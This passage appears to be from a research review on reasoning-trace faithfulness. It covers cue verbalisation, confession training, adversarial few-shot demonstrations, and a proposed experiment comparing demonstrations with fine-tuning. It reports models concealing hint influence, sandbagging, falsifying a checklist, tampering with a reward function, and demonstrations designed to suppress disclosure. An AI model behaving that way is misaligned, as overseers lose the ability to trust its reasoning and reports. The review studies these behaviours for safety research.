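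Llama's decline was partly a breakdown in its reasoning. When asked to diagnose a man with a painful eye, the fine-tuned model wrote almost the same sentence about pain and blurry vision step after step. An answer can't depend much on a trace like that, but the model isn't concealing anything. The tests also don't measure the effect of cues, so they can't show whether fine-tuning made the model less likely to report an influence.

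The effect doesn't always go in the same direction. In the Harvard experiment, fine-tuning the same Llama model on bare answers raised its early-answering score on LogiQA. Both results suggest that training on answers alone changes how the answer relates to the reasoning trace, and the direction of the change seems to depend on the questions. Training on reasoning may have a more consistent effect. *Making Reasoning Matter* (2024) reports that models whose earlier training included reasoning traces or instructions relied more on their reasoning than other models did. This evidence is only suggestive, because the existing models it compares also differ in other ways.

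### Training a model to confess

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early version of a method in which a model reports when it has broken instructions or taken a shortcut. After its answer, the model writes a confession, separate from its reasoning trace, that lists what the answer should have achieved and whether it did. A judge model rewards the confession only for honesty, and admitting a fault doesn't reduce the reward for the answer. The researchers trained GPT-5 this way and, according to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, added the confession step to 25% of its training.

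The judge can make mistakes, so a model might learn to fool it. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that honesty will usually be easier. Suppose a model has cheated on a programming task, and the judge would believe a denial half the time. Confessing earns more reward on average than denying if the judge accepts an honest confession more than half the time. That should be easy to achieve, because a model that knows how it cheated can point to the evidence.

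In one experiment that supports the argument, the researchers asked a model for texts with an exact number of words in each sentence. A judge that was bad at counting graded both the answers and the confessions. The model learned to write the required number in brackets after each sentence, whatever the true count. The judge became worse at spotting failed answers as training went on, but the accuracy of the confessions rose to nearly 100%.

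Barak and colleagues also tested the model on kinds of misbehaviour outside its training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to admit clearly that it had failed an objective, whereas before it had often claimed to be unsure. An exception was a test of sandbagging (deliberately doing badly), in which the prompt said that a model scoring above 50% would not be deployed. After training, the model often admitted that it had submitted wrong answers, but didn't say that it had done so to stay below the threshold, a motive that transparent reasoning would have to include.

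In many tests of whether a hint had influenced an answer, a monitor that read the model's confession also did worse than one that read its reasoning trace. Barak and colleagues find this unsurprising because they designed confessions to report wrongdoing, and following a hint need not break any rule. One advantage of the method is that it does not reward or penalise the model for what its trace reveals. Other research has found that such penalties can teach a model to hide its reasoning while it goes on misbehaving.

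### Do the models learn openness or only its wording?

Training a model to admit what influenced it might only teach it to sound open, by writing "I notice the hint" whenever a prompt contains one. Researchers can check this by counting false admissions, in which the model writes in its trace that a cue changed its answer when it didn't.

Verbalisation fine-tuning passes this check before reinforcement learning. On held-out cues, the model admitted being influenced in 43% of the responses that the cue had influenced and in only 3% of those that it had not. The two rates would have been similar if the model were merely reacting to the presence of a cue.

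The evidence is much weaker after reinforcement learning. Turpin and colleagues tracked balanced accuracy, the average of the verbalisation rate and the share of uninfluenced responses without a false admission. Chance is 50%. The model started at 68%, peaked at 77% partway through reinforcement learning, then fell to 57% as it came to report the cue as an influence almost every time. By the end, the cue influenced every response, so the 94% verbalisation rate could come from a model that recognises influence well or from one that has learned to report every cue as an influence. The researchers suspect a more realistic mixture of tasks would prevent this, but they haven't tested it.

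The admissions also became less informative. Before reinforcement learning, most of them named both the cued answer and the one the reasoning supported. Afterwards, most only noted that there was a hint, so a reader could no longer tell what the model would otherwise have answered. Some of the language also began to appear in responses to prompts without cues. In one trace, the model said it was biased toward one of the first options it had considered. Turpin and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model had invented this bias or correctly reported a preference for earlier options.

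Counterfactual simulation training deals with the objection more directly, because false admissions mislead the simulator and so count against a trace during training. On SNLI, the false-alarm rate was below 3% and recall was 87%, which is the best evidence in these studies that a model can learn to tell when a cue has influenced it. In a variation on the experiment, however, Hase and Potts removed the cue from the question that gpt-oss-20b saw and put it in the one that the simulator had to predict. The model learned to describe how it would respond to a particular cue, but it had no way to know which cue the simulator's question contained and had to guess. Its traces looked candid, but they were useless to the simulator whenever the guess was wrong.

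Even if a trained model accurately admits what influenced it, the admission may not describe how the model reached its answers before training. Hase and Potts give an example in which a woman asks whether she was wrong to eat her husband's last doughnut, and the user suggests that she wasn't. Before training, gpt-oss-120b noted in its trace that the user thought the answer was "no", but the only reason it gave for agreeing was that the offence was minor. After training, it first argued that eating the doughnut was unacceptable, then wrote that it would adjust its response to the user's opinion, and answered "no". Training may have led the model to report an influence that was already there, or it may have taught the model to reason independently, look for a cue and then defer to it in writing.

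This hardly matters to someone monitoring the trained model, because what moved the answer appears in the trace either way. It matters more for influences that the training didn't cover. A model that has learned to look for influences might report a bias that nobody planted, such as a preference for men as nurses, but a model that has learned to defer in writing probably wouldn't, because it would report only the influences it handles that way. Deleting the admission and letting the model continue would help distinguish the two, since a model already swayed by the cue should still give the cued answer.

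## What misleading in-context examples do to reasoning traces

Most of the cues in the training experiments were sentences next to the question, such as the one about the professor. A set of demonstrations can also contain a cue, even when no sentence in it recommends an answer. Because demonstrations can include reasoning traces for the model to imitate, they may change how the model reports its reasons as well as what it answers.

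### Three kinds of adversarial demonstration

Researchers who want to mislead a model with examples can choose among three designs.

- In a hidden answer pattern, every example is correct, but the correct options share an irrelevant feature. They might all be option A, or all have a black square next to them. The pattern then points to a wrong option in the new question.
- With wrong labels, at least one example gives an incorrect answer. In the version that the studies below use, the mislabelled example is the very question that the model has to answer next.
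- In a demonstration of silent cue use, the example question contains a cue, such as a professor's opinion. The trace argues for the cued option on other grounds, never mentions the cue, and ends with the cued answer. The new question contains a cue as well.

Examples with hidden patterns or wrong labels add a new influence on the model's answer, and the experimenter checks whether the reasoning trace reports it. These examples usually contain only questions and answers, so they don't show the model how to report or conceal an influence. Demonstrations that use a cue without mentioning it do show concealment, and only they target the model's habit of reporting influences.

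In a hypothetical set of 100 responses, a model follows the professor's opinion 20 times and says so in 12 of them. If a wrong label in the prompt sways another 15 responses, transparency about the label depends on how many of those 15 traces mention it. The 12 reports about the professor may not change. Demonstrations that use a cue without mentioning it might leave all the model's answers unchanged but cut the reports about the professor from 12 to 3. Unreported influence would then rise from 8 responses to 17.

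### When the answer is always A

The always-A design comes from the 2023 study by Miles Turpin and others that introduced the cue test. They tested GPT-3.5 and other models of the time on problems from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. In one condition, the prompt began with multiple-choice examples whose answers were all A.

A person skimming such a prompt might not notice the pattern, but if correct answers fell at random among four options, ten As in a row would turn up only about once in a million prompts. It is therefore fairly reasonable for a model to predict another A.

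The pattern made the models more likely to answer A on new questions, which lowered their accuracy wherever A was wrong. The traces worried researchers because they justified A from the content of the question and, as Chua and colleagues recount, did not mention the features that had biased the models. In some settings, writing a trace even led a model to give a biased answer when it would have given an unbiased one if it had answered directly.

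The design doesn't work on every model. When Chua and colleagues assembled a set of biases in 2024, they tried always-A on the version of GPT-3.5 they were using, but dropped it because it didn't bias the model enough to give a usable signal. A pattern based on repetitive algebra problems also had no effect when the model reasoned step by step. If a pattern doesn't influence a model's answers, there is no verbalisation rate to measure. The same version of GPT-3.5 still wasn't robust to misleading examples in general, since black squares strongly influenced its answers.

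### Few-shot cues and reasoning models

All of those models predate reasoning models. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, tested three early reasoning models and seven ordinary ones on MMLU questions with several kinds of cue. Their black-square prompts began with questions the models could already answer, with a square next to each correct option. The MMLU question came next, with the square beside an option that might be wrong. They repeated the test with white squares, in case the black ones had appeared in the models' training data. In the wrong-label prompts, the examples included the final question with an incorrect answer, along with a warning that some labels might be wrong.

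They ran the simpler version of the cue test, which compares a model's answers with and without the cue, and had a judge model read the traces.

The table pairs each reasoning model with its closest ordinary counterpart. "Switched" is the cue influence rate and "reported" is the verbalisation rate. "Silent" is the effective cue influence rate, calculated here from the other two.

| | Squares: switched | Reported | Silent | Wrong label: switched | Reported | Silent |
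|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 12.9% | 25% | 9.6% | 9.5% | 25% | 7.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 20.4% | 1% | 20.2% | 15.2% | 0% | 15.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 21.6% | 35% | 14.0% | 21.8% | 49% | 11.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 15.1% | 1% | 15.0% | 20.2% | 2% | 19.9% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview (reasoning) | 15.8% | 17% | 13.1% | 15.4% | 14% | 13.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 13.9% | 1% | 13.8% | 7.4% | 0% | 7.4% |

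The reasoning models reported few-shot cues far more often than the ordinary models, which all did so less than 4% of the time. However, their silent rate, meaning how often a cue changed the answer without being reported, wasn't always lower. DeepSeek-R1 had about half the silent rate of its ordinary counterpart with either cue. Gemini's reasoning model had a clearly lower rate than its counterpart with wrong labels, but nearly the same rate with squares. QwQ's silent rate with wrong labels was almost twice that of the ordinary Qwen model, because it copied the label twice as often and usually didn't say so. The two Qwen models differ in size as well as training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning training. A few of the silent switches are also noise, since adding a harmless phrase to the prompt changed between 1% and 4% of answers.

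The three reasoning models mentioned few-shot cues less often than a plain opinion. They mentioned the professor in 47% to 68% of the responses that his opinion had changed, compared with 17% to 35% for black squares. White squares gave similar results to black ones, so familiarity with the test probably doesn't explain much. Chua and Evans suggest that models may treat some influences as more acceptable to mention than others. When the examples have wrong labels, a model that mentions their influence admits to an error that the prompt had warned about. Hidden patterns may pose a different difficulty, because the model has no sentence to cite and must describe what the examples have in common. Gemini did this in one trace, noting that a square marked each correct answer in the examples and concluding that it should follow the pattern.

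Some of the reports were false. Chua and Evans measured precision, the share of reported influences that had changed the answer. With black squares, precision was 88% for Gemini, 87% for QwQ and 68% for DeepSeek-R1. With wrong labels, it was 84% for Gemini, 49% (±15 percentage points) for QwQ and 37% (±11) for DeepSeek-R1. More than half of DeepSeek-R1's apparent admissions about the label therefore came from responses that the label had not changed. The judge may have misread some of these responses, but a reader who trusted such admissions would often wrongly blame the label.

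The study also offers some evidence on how models might learn to report what influences them. Chua and Evans told the ordinary models in the system prompt to include all relevant factors in their reasoning, but this didn't significantly raise their verbalisation rates. Fine-tuning had more effect. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's traces reported the professor's influence 48% of the time, while the original Llama almost never did. The trained model acquired most of R1's tendency to report a stated opinion, but only about a third of its tendency to report a pattern in examples, reporting black squares 9% of the time compared with R1's 25%.

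Training could also make a model less likely to report the cue. Chua and Evans had GPT-4o grade pairs of responses that gave the same answer, only one of which reported the cue. When the cue was black squares, GPT-4o preferred the one that left it out in 86% of Gemini's pairs and 95% of QwQ's. Developers often train ordinary models with a grader that scores the whole response, and a grader with this preference would teach a model to leave the cue out. GPT-4o was a stand-in for the graders developers use, so the evidence is indirect.

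*Lie to Me* covers twelve newer open-weight reasoning models and six kinds of hint. Among responses influenced by a hint, the share that acknowledged it ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across the models. Those figures combine all six kinds of hint, but acknowledgment varied greatly by kind and was only 35.5% for hints that appealed to consistency. The overall rates therefore can't show whether newer models have become better at reporting patterns or wrong labels in examples.

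### How fine-tuned models handle few-shot cues

Three of the held-out biases in the consistency-training experiment by Chua and colleagues came from few-shot examples: black squares, wrong labels, and a hidden pattern in judgements about bets. In the betting task, the model had to say whether each bet was worth taking, which depends on the odds, not the outcome. In the examples, good bets always won and bad bets always lost, so a model could judge them correctly from the outcome alone. In the final question, the outcome pointed to the wrong judgement.

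The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, the model chose the cued wrong answer with the bias than without it. The control model was trained further on its own responses to ordinary prompts.

| Few-shot bias | GPT-3.5 | Control | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Black squares | 52 | 34 | 21 |
| Outcome of bets | 34 | 33 | 25 |

Training on a user's suggestion reduced the effect of a wrong label by 71%, of black squares by 59% and of betting examples with misleading outcomes by 27%. A wrong label resembles the suggestion most closely, because both state that a particular option is correct. The betting examples contain no such statement, and each one is correct by itself, so the model has nothing obvious to ignore. Three results are too few to show that this training protects least against the best-hidden biases, and Chua and colleagues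 saw no obvious pattern across their full set.

The control, which included no consistency training, accounts for more than half of the improvement on black squares and 8 points of the 26-point improvement with wrong labels. Consistency training also did not fully restore accuracy. The trained model answered 59% of questions correctly without a bias, 48% with a wrong label and 41% with black squares.

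Chua and colleagues checked responses for admissions of bias. Across all three models, 266 of these responses had followed one of the three few-shot biases, and none mentioned it. Only 75 of the 266 came from the consistency-trained model, too few to rule out a true admission rate of up to about 4% for that model. Some of these reasoning traces were also persuasive. One question asked what would produce stronger economic growth, and the correct answer was investment tax credits. After seeing the question with a wrong label, GPT-3.5 argued that a falling stock of capital goods can be a sign that businesses are investing in newer, more efficient technology. A reader who hadn't seen the prompt might well take this for an honest mistake about economics.

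Verbalisation fine-tuning is meant to make such influences visible. Turpin and colleagues used black squares as one of two cues in this training. After reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned model followed those two cues without reporting them in 0.3% of responses, compared with 99% for both the model without preparatory training and the consistency-trained model.

After reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned model verbalised the five held-out cues, which included wrong labels, at an average rate of 94%. If the average weights each cue equally, the rate for wrong labels must have been at least about 70%, because the other four rates can't exceed 100%. The consistency-trained model never verbalised the wrong label after reinforcement learning.

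In the stricter experiment, where neither the fine-tuning nor the reinforcement learning included wrong labels, the average is less informative. The fine-tuned model reported three cues absent from both stages, including wrong labels, an average of 74% of the time. Its rate for wrong labels could be as low as 22% if it always reported the other two. Fine-tuning can evidently help a model report the influence of demonstrations, but how much it helps with an unfamiliar few-shot cue remains uncertain.

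A trace can also report a few-shot cue incompletely. One trace from the fine-tuned model before reinforcement learning describes a black square on option C as directing the answer there. It omits that the correct answers in the earlier examples all had squares too, which is why the square influenced the answer. The Gemini trace described above includes that connection. Both traces count as reports of the cue, but only Gemini's would help a reader find the source of the problem in the prompt.

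### Honest on the first attempt

These experiments add a fixed set of examples to the prompt. In longer interactions, a model's own earlier attempts fill the prompt and can have a similar effect. McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Honesty to Subterfuge* with OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o1-mini and o1-preview, without changing the models' weights.

In the main task, the model helps a user who is running an expensive training experiment. It has to check whether a list of preparations is complete, and some of the items assigned to the model itself are unfinished. The model gets a low reward for reporting this honestly and a high one for making the list look complete. After a low-reward attempt, the researchers show the model its reward, ask it to reflect on how to do better, and let it try again. All the earlier attempts and reflections stay in the prompt.

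With a single attempt, the models almost never cheated. GPT-4o-mini cheated in none of 10,240 trials, GPT-4o in 0.2% of 1,024, and o1-mini in 1.1% of 256. With repeated reflection, GPT-4o-mini cheated at some point in 2% of runs, and the other models' rates rose to as high as 97%. More capable models generally found the dishonest strategy more often and after fewer attempts.

These rates count a run as successful if any attempt succeeds, so they would rise somewhat with more attempts even if the attempts had no effect on each other. If each attempt had a 1.1% chance of success, ten independent attempts would produce at least one success about 10% of the time. That is far below 97%, so the reflections and rewards in the prompt must have changed the model's behaviour. Each failed attempt works rather like a demonstration with a wrong label, since it shows an honest report followed by a low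 score.

Testing GPT-4o-mini only on single, clean prompts would have produced more than ten thousand honest responses and good statistical evidence that cheating was extremely rare, but only for prompts without a history of failed attempts. Tests of transparency have the same problem, since a high verbalisation rate on isolated questions may fall once contrary examples accumulate.

The comparison with transparency has limits. McKee-Reid and colleagues measured whether the models cheated and did not test whether the traces stated the real reasons. In a transcript they selected as an illustration, a GPT-4o-mini model previously trained on similar tasks truthfully reports that the checklist is unfinished, plans its deception openly in a reflection, and then carries it out. Anyone reading the reflection would have caught the deception. Cheating was also the only way to raise the score in these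 tasks. In the most extreme task, which required the model to tamper with its own reward function, reflection without fine-tuning never succeeded.

Strategies that a model discovers in its prompt can end up in its weights. McKee-Reid and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on its own high-reward attempts over a sequence of tasks. When they let the model reflect while it made these attempts, two of three training runs produced models that occasionally tampered with the reward function, even on a single attempt with no reflections in the prompt. None of the three runs without reflection produced tampering, but two of them ended early because the model had produced too few successful attempts to train on. With so few runs, the comparison is suggestive at best. Still, it shows why a developer who fine-tunes on a model's own outputs needs to know what the prompt contained when the model wrote them.

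### The missing test of silent demonstrations

The few-shot experiments measure how often models report an influence that examples have created, but not whether examples can stop a model from reporting influences it would otherwise have disclosed. A limited search found no published experiment that puts demonstrations of silent cue use in the prompt and measures the change in the verbalisation rate. It also found no study that makes one model transparent through demonstrations and another through fine-tuning, then exposes both to the same adversarial examples. The results above with hidden patterns and wrong labels don't cover models made transparent by demonstrations, because all the trained models were fine-tuned.

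*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes a related intervention, which inserts a fragment of reasoning into the model's own thinking passage with an instruction to leave out something the answer would normally include. One fragment contains an instruction to avoid mentioning Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups have adopted his name, while another gives hatred of humans as the reason. The inserted reasoning affects the output, but the models tend not to disclose this. However, the fragment is a direct instruction for one answer, whereas demonstrations would have to use other questions to teach a general habit of silence.

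We might expect demonstrations of silence to work, because the belief-updating formula predicts that enough contrary examples can outweigh training, and models readily copy the form of the reasoning in their prompt. But silence is hard to demonstrate, because a trace that hides the professor's influence may look exactly like one written when he had none. If the cued answer is correct, the example is indistinguishable from ordinary good reasoning. If it is wrong, the example is stronger evidence that the answer came from the cue, but the model may also learn to follow cues, not just to leave them out of its reasoning. Either change could cause a rise in silent cue-following.

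Models also follow many cues without disclosing it, even when no demonstrations encourage silence. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) reports that eleven models all followed simple hints more often than chance would explain, frequently without saying so. Any effect of silent demonstrations would have to appear as a further drop in disclosure. DeepSeek-R1, for example, already failed to mention black squares in 75% of the responses that the squares had changed, so examples of silence could lower its verbalisation rate by at most 25 percentage points.

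When following the hint required more complicated computation, the rate at which most of the eleven models followed it without saying so fell almost to chance. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed these hints often but nearly always disclosed them. A model can copy a label or choose the option with a square without any written working, so the few-shot cues in this section are the kind it can most easily use without disclosing them. Demonstrations might suppress reports of these cues but not of cues that the model must work through in writing to reach the answer.

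## How a fair test between the two methods would be run

Researchers could run the missing experiment by combining parts they have already tried separately. It needs one model, one set of honest examples, and demonstrations of silent cue use, in which the reasoning trace leaves out a cue that influenced it.

### Four versions of one model

The experimenter starts with 64 honest examples. In most of them, a cue changes the answer and the trace admits it. In the rest, the cue makes no difference and the trace doesn't blame it. These examples produce four versions of the model:

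- The untreated version never sees them.
- The demonstration version has them in its prompt.
- The fine-tuned version has trained on them.
- The combined version has trained on them and also has them in its prompt.

Each of the four versions then answers test questions with held-out cues under nine conditions, making 36 cells. One condition has no extra examples, four have 1, 4, 16 or 64 adversarial demonstrations, and four have neutral examples that match those demonstrations in number and length. A neutral example is an ordinary question without a cue, answered with ordinary reasoning.

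| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Demonstration against untreated, no extra examples | What honest examples achieve in the prompt |
| Fine-tuned against untreated, no extra examples | What the same examples achieve as training data |
| Combined against fine-tuned, no extra examples | Whether demonstrations add anything after training |
| Neutral against no extra examples, within one version | The effect of a longer prompt |
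| Adversarial against neutral, same version and number | The effect of what the adversarial examples show |
| The adversarial-against-neutral drop in the demonstration version, set against the same drop in the fine-tuned version | Which method better withstands contrary examples |

The experiment is meant to compare the two drops in verbalisation rate, and the comparison should use log-odds. A drop from 43% to 30% lowers the log-odds by 0.57, while a drop from 90% to 77%, also 13 points, lowers them by 0.99. The experimenter can also remove any difference in starting rates by saving copies of the model during fine-tuning and picking one that reports cues as often as the demonstration version does.

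### Making the conditions comparable

Sixteen adversarial examples would make up 20% of the examples in the demonstration version's prompt, which also contains honest ones, but 100% in the fine-tuned version's prompt. Both the untreated and the fine-tuned version would therefore need 64 neutral examples in place of the honest ones. Honest examples in the demonstration prompt can still counteract adversarial ones directly, but that is part of how demonstrations work. A side experiment could fine-tune a model on 64 honest and 64 adversarial examples together, to test whether contradictory examples have the same effect in training as in a prompt.

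The test also needs to control for order, since adversarial examples placed just before the question might have more influence only because they are the most recent. The experimenter can put the honest examples first for a third of the questions, put the adversarial examples first for another third, and shuffle the two together for the rest. The average over these arrangements is the fairest summary of each method, but the result for the worst arrangement also matters because an attacker would choose that one.

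Both methods should also get the same amount of data, which they didn't in Ley and colleagues' comparison. Turpin and colleagues used 3,352 examples for verbalisation fine-tuning, many more than anyone would normally put in a prompt. *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (2025) raises the same objection to comparing raw scores of base and instruction-tuned models.

Using the same 64 examples for both methods solves this problem but may leave the fine-tuned model undertrained, so the experimenter should use separate validation questions to choose the number of passes through the data. Fine-tuning another copy of the model on several thousand examples would show what the method can do as developers normally use it. The results of this practical comparison should be reported separately from those of the matched one.

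Long prompts can degrade performance regardless of their content. For their largest datasets, Lampinen and colleagues included only one-eighth of the documents in the prompt, partly because longer prompts caused interference. The neutral examples measure this effect. Accuracy on questions without cues, recorded in every cell, would show whether the model's reasoning was getting worse in general.

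The experimenter can write two traces for each adversarial question, both ending in the same cued answer but only one mentioning the cue. This separates learning to follow cues from learning to leave them out of the trace. If the model reports cues less often after 64 traces that omit them than after 64 that mention them, the omission caused the difference.

The kinds of cue also need to be divided among the honest examples, the adversarial examples and the test. Hase and Potts used twelve kinds, which would allow four for each. If the adversarial examples contained the test cues, the attack would use information that was unavailable in training. A separate run could include those cues in the adversarial examples as a worst case.

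### When the cue stops working

Suppose that in 1,000 neutral-condition responses, the cue changes 100 answers, and 43 of the traces for those answers include a mention of it. With adversarial examples, the cue changes only 40 answers, and 17 of their traces include a mention. The number of mentions has fallen by more than half, but the verbalisation rate is still about 43%. The examples have weakened the cue without making the model less likely to mention its influence. In another run, the cue changes 300 answers, and 60 of their traces include a mention. There are more mentions than before, but the rate has dropped to 20%.

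The rate can also mislead because adversarial examples may change which questions the cue influences. If they make the model follow cues on easy questions, where it needs no written reasoning, the rate could fall even though nothing changed on the original questions. A second analysis should therefore cover only questions where the cue influences the answer in every condition, which requires several responses per question. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026) used ten responses with the cue and ten without to select questions for one of its analyses, and kept those where the cue raised the frequency of the cued answer by more than 20 percentage points.

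A pilot study can find cues that change the model's answers. In the medical questions that Linzmayer and Elhadad used, GPT-5.4 gave a wrong answer more often when the prompt asserted it without support. The rate rose by 71 percentage points when the prompt attributed the assertion to an authority, but by only 4 when the prompt attributed it to the patient.

### Scoring the responses

In the moved-cue test, a model that guesses will sometimes appear to follow the cue by chance. Two random guesses both match the cue 6% of the time with four options and 25% of the time with two. Hase and Potts had good reason to use two-option questions, because any change of answer must then be toward the cue or away from it. But four options are safer when real influence may be as low as 10%. The experimenter should also run each question twice without a cue, count how often both answers match the options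 the cue would have marked, and subtract that chance rate.

Researchers need to count false admissions separately in every cell. Suppose adversarial examples lower the verbalisation rate from 43% to 30% and the false-admission rate from 3% to 2%. The model's admissions are then about as informative as before, because an admission was about 14 times as likely in an influenced response as in an uninfluenced one and is now 15 times as likely. If false admissions stay at 3%, the ratio drops to 10, and an admission is weaker evidence of influence.

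Linzmayer and Elhadad adapted a method from earlier work that can show whether a trace carries the cue's influence even when it doesn't mention the cue. They cut such a trace at several points, attached each opening portion to the same question without the cue, and had the model answer 30 times. The wrong answer typically became as likely as not about a third of the way through the trace when the cue was fabricated medical evidence, and about 72% of the way through when it was a bare assertion. Each figure rests on only 20 traces from one model, and there were no matched traces from uncued questions. In the crossed experiment, the method could show whether adversarial examples only stop the model from acknowledging the cue or also change how the cue shapes its argument.

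Planted cues are a narrow test, and a set of cases with influences that nobody planted would show whether any gain in openness extends to them. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in *Would This Change Your Answer?* by searching for causes of unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a programming function named `randomNum(max, min)` in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 when they renamed the parameters to `a` and `b`. They counted an edit as having an effect if it changed the behaviour's rate by at least 50 percentage points and as having none if it changed the rate by at most 15, and they discarded the cases in between. They also excluded edits that changed several things at once.

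### How reliable the judge has to be

With tens of thousands of traces, a language model will usually have to judge whether each one reports the cue. To test how much the choice of judge matters, Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 traces, all from responses in which a hint had changed the answer. The share of traces classified as acknowledging the hint was 74.4% with a list of 38 text patterns, 82.6% with the same patterns backed by a panel of three language models, and 69.7% with Claude Sonnet 4. The last two differ by 12.9 points, about as much as the drop from 43% to 30% that the crossed experiment might need to detect.

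The disagreement was greatest for hints that state someone's opinion, such as the professor cue. The patterns and panel counted 97.3% of these traces as acknowledgements and Claude 53.9%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.06. In 883 traces, the patterns and panel found an acknowledgement and Claude did not, and the reverse happened in two. In a typical disputed trace, the model mentions that the professor suggested B, works through the chemistry and reports reaching B as well, but doesn't present the professor's opinion as a reason for its answer. Whether that counts as transparent depends on the definition, and Young considers both readings defensible. The choice of method also affected rankings, with Qwen3.5-27B coming first of twelve models by one method and seventh by the other.

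Using the same judge throughout removes some of this problem, because its strictness is then the same in every cell. But adversarial examples might turn clear admissions into passing mentions, in which case a strict judge would record a large drop and a lenient judge would record no change. Young recommends applying at least two classifiers, publishing the full judge prompts and reporting the range of results. In the crossed experiment, comparing the strict and lenient verdicts could also reveal a particular kind of damage, where stated dependence falls but mentions do not.

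Agreement between classifiers doesn't show that either is right. Young had no human labels, and *Lie to Me*, the source of his traces, used agreement between classifiers as its check. Other researchers compared judges with people, with mixed results. A human annotator working blind on 100 items agreed with Linzmayer and Elhadad's medical judge at a kappa of 0.94, but that judge only had to decide whether the text mentioned the cue. Zaman and Srivastava's judge, which had a different task, matched their own annotations 80% of the time.

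Even a judge whose errors are the same in every cell makes a real difference harder to detect. If it catches 90% of true reports and wrongly finds one in 10% of silent traces, a true drop of 13 points is measured as 10.4 points. The sample checked by humans should cover every condition and cue. It should also include enough traces that the judge marked as false admissions, because a random sample of 100 would contain very few of them.

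The wording of the judge's prompt also matters. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports that which reasoning errors a judge catches depends partly on which types the operator already suspects. The experimenter should therefore settle the wording before seeing the results. The judge should see the test question, the cue and the trace, but not the blocks of examples, which could influence the judge as easily as the model under test.

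### How many questions it takes

Suppose that a version reports the cue in 43% of influenced responses with neutral examples, the rate that Turpin and colleagues reached on held-out cues before reinforcement learning. The experimenter wants to detect a drop to 30% with adversarial examples. The usual formula for comparing two proportions, *p*₁ and *p*₂ with average *p̄*, is

*n* = [1.96 √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

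The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With *p*₁ = 0.43 and *p*₂ = 0.30, *n* is about 214 influenced responses in each cell. If the cue changes 10% of answers, getting that many requires about 2,140 questions. The imperfect judge described above raises these numbers to about 345 influenced responses and 3,450 questions.

Moving the cue requires two responses per question, so all 36 cells would need about 154,000 responses. Judging one response from each pair would be cheap by comparison, costing about $370 at the rate Young paid to have Claude read traces ($48.99 for 10,276).

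Not all published studies are large enough. Turpin and colleagues had 1,000 test questions, which at a 10% influence rate gives about 100 influenced responses for a single cue. A comparison of that size has roughly an even chance of detecting a drop from 43% to 30%, and an 80% chance only if the drop is to about 24%. Hase and Potts used 2,000 test questions, and their held-out cues changed 16% of gpt-oss-120b's answers before training, which gives about 320 influenced responses. Young had 10,276 influenced responses in total, but only 650 of them came from hints appealing to consistency, or about 54 for each of the twelve models.

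Comparing the two methods' drops takes more data than detecting one drop, because the estimate combines the random error of four cells (each method with and without adversarial examples). If adversarial examples lower reporting from 43% to 30% in the demonstration version and leave it at 43% in the fine-tuned one, the comparison needs about 440 influenced responses in each cell, or 4,400 questions.

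Repeated answers to the same question can't replace answers to new questions, because answers to the same question tend to be similar. The results also depend on chance in the choice of the 64 honest examples and in the training run. Hase and Potts repeated each experiment with five random seeds and calculated uncertainty by resampling both questions and seeds. In this test, the experimenter could draw five sets of honest examples and use each set both as demonstrations and as training data.

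### What the curves would mean

The test produces a curve for each version, showing how often it reports the cue as the number of adversarial examples grows. The figures below are invented, on the assumption that the demonstration version follows the belief-updating formula. They show three ways the fine-tuned version might differ.

| Adversarial examples | Demonstration version | Fine-tuned: constant gap | Fine-tuned: delayed collapse | Fine-tuned: no collapse |
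|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 95% | 73% | 73% |
| 1 | 50% | 88% | 68% | 69% |
| 4 | 27% | 73% | 62% | 62% |
| 16 | 5% | 27% | 50% | 55% |
| 64 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 27% | 51% |

If the gap is constant, the fine-tuned version's log-odds stay 2 above the demonstration version's as adversarial examples are added. Training has then changed only the offset, so enough adversarial examples will still overcome it. The constant gap is hard to see in percentages, because the difference between them widens and then almost disappears.

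In a delayed collapse, both versions start at 73%, but each adversarial example has a quarter of its usual effect on the fine-tuned version. Reporting falls to 50% after 16 examples instead of one. In that case, limiting prompt length might be a useful safeguard.

If there is no collapse, the effect of each added example shrinks so fast that reporting levels off, here at 50%. Of the three results, only this one would suggest that training can protect transparency however many examples an attacker adds. It is hard to distinguish from a delayed collapse at 16 examples, where the rates are 55% and 50% and telling them apart would take about 1,560 influenced responses per cell. At 64 examples, the rates are 51% and 27%, and about 60 responses per cell would be enough.

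The curves could also favour demonstrations. The untreated version is the baseline for both methods. If a treated version's reporting rate falls to the untreated rate, the adversarial examples have undone the treatment. If it falls further, they have also suppressed reports that the model would have made without treatment.

The formula may not fit, since Bigelow and colleagues tested it on one-word answers. Five points are also few for estimating its three parameters, so adding conditions with 2, 8 and 32 examples would give a better check. Even a curve that is flat up to 64 examples wouldn't prove that reporting would persist with 256.

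## Evidence from deployed models and what it means for trust in reasoning traces

Researchers can test models as released, without adding demonstrations or fine-tuning. The results give a baseline that either method would have to improve on.

### How often models report a planted cue

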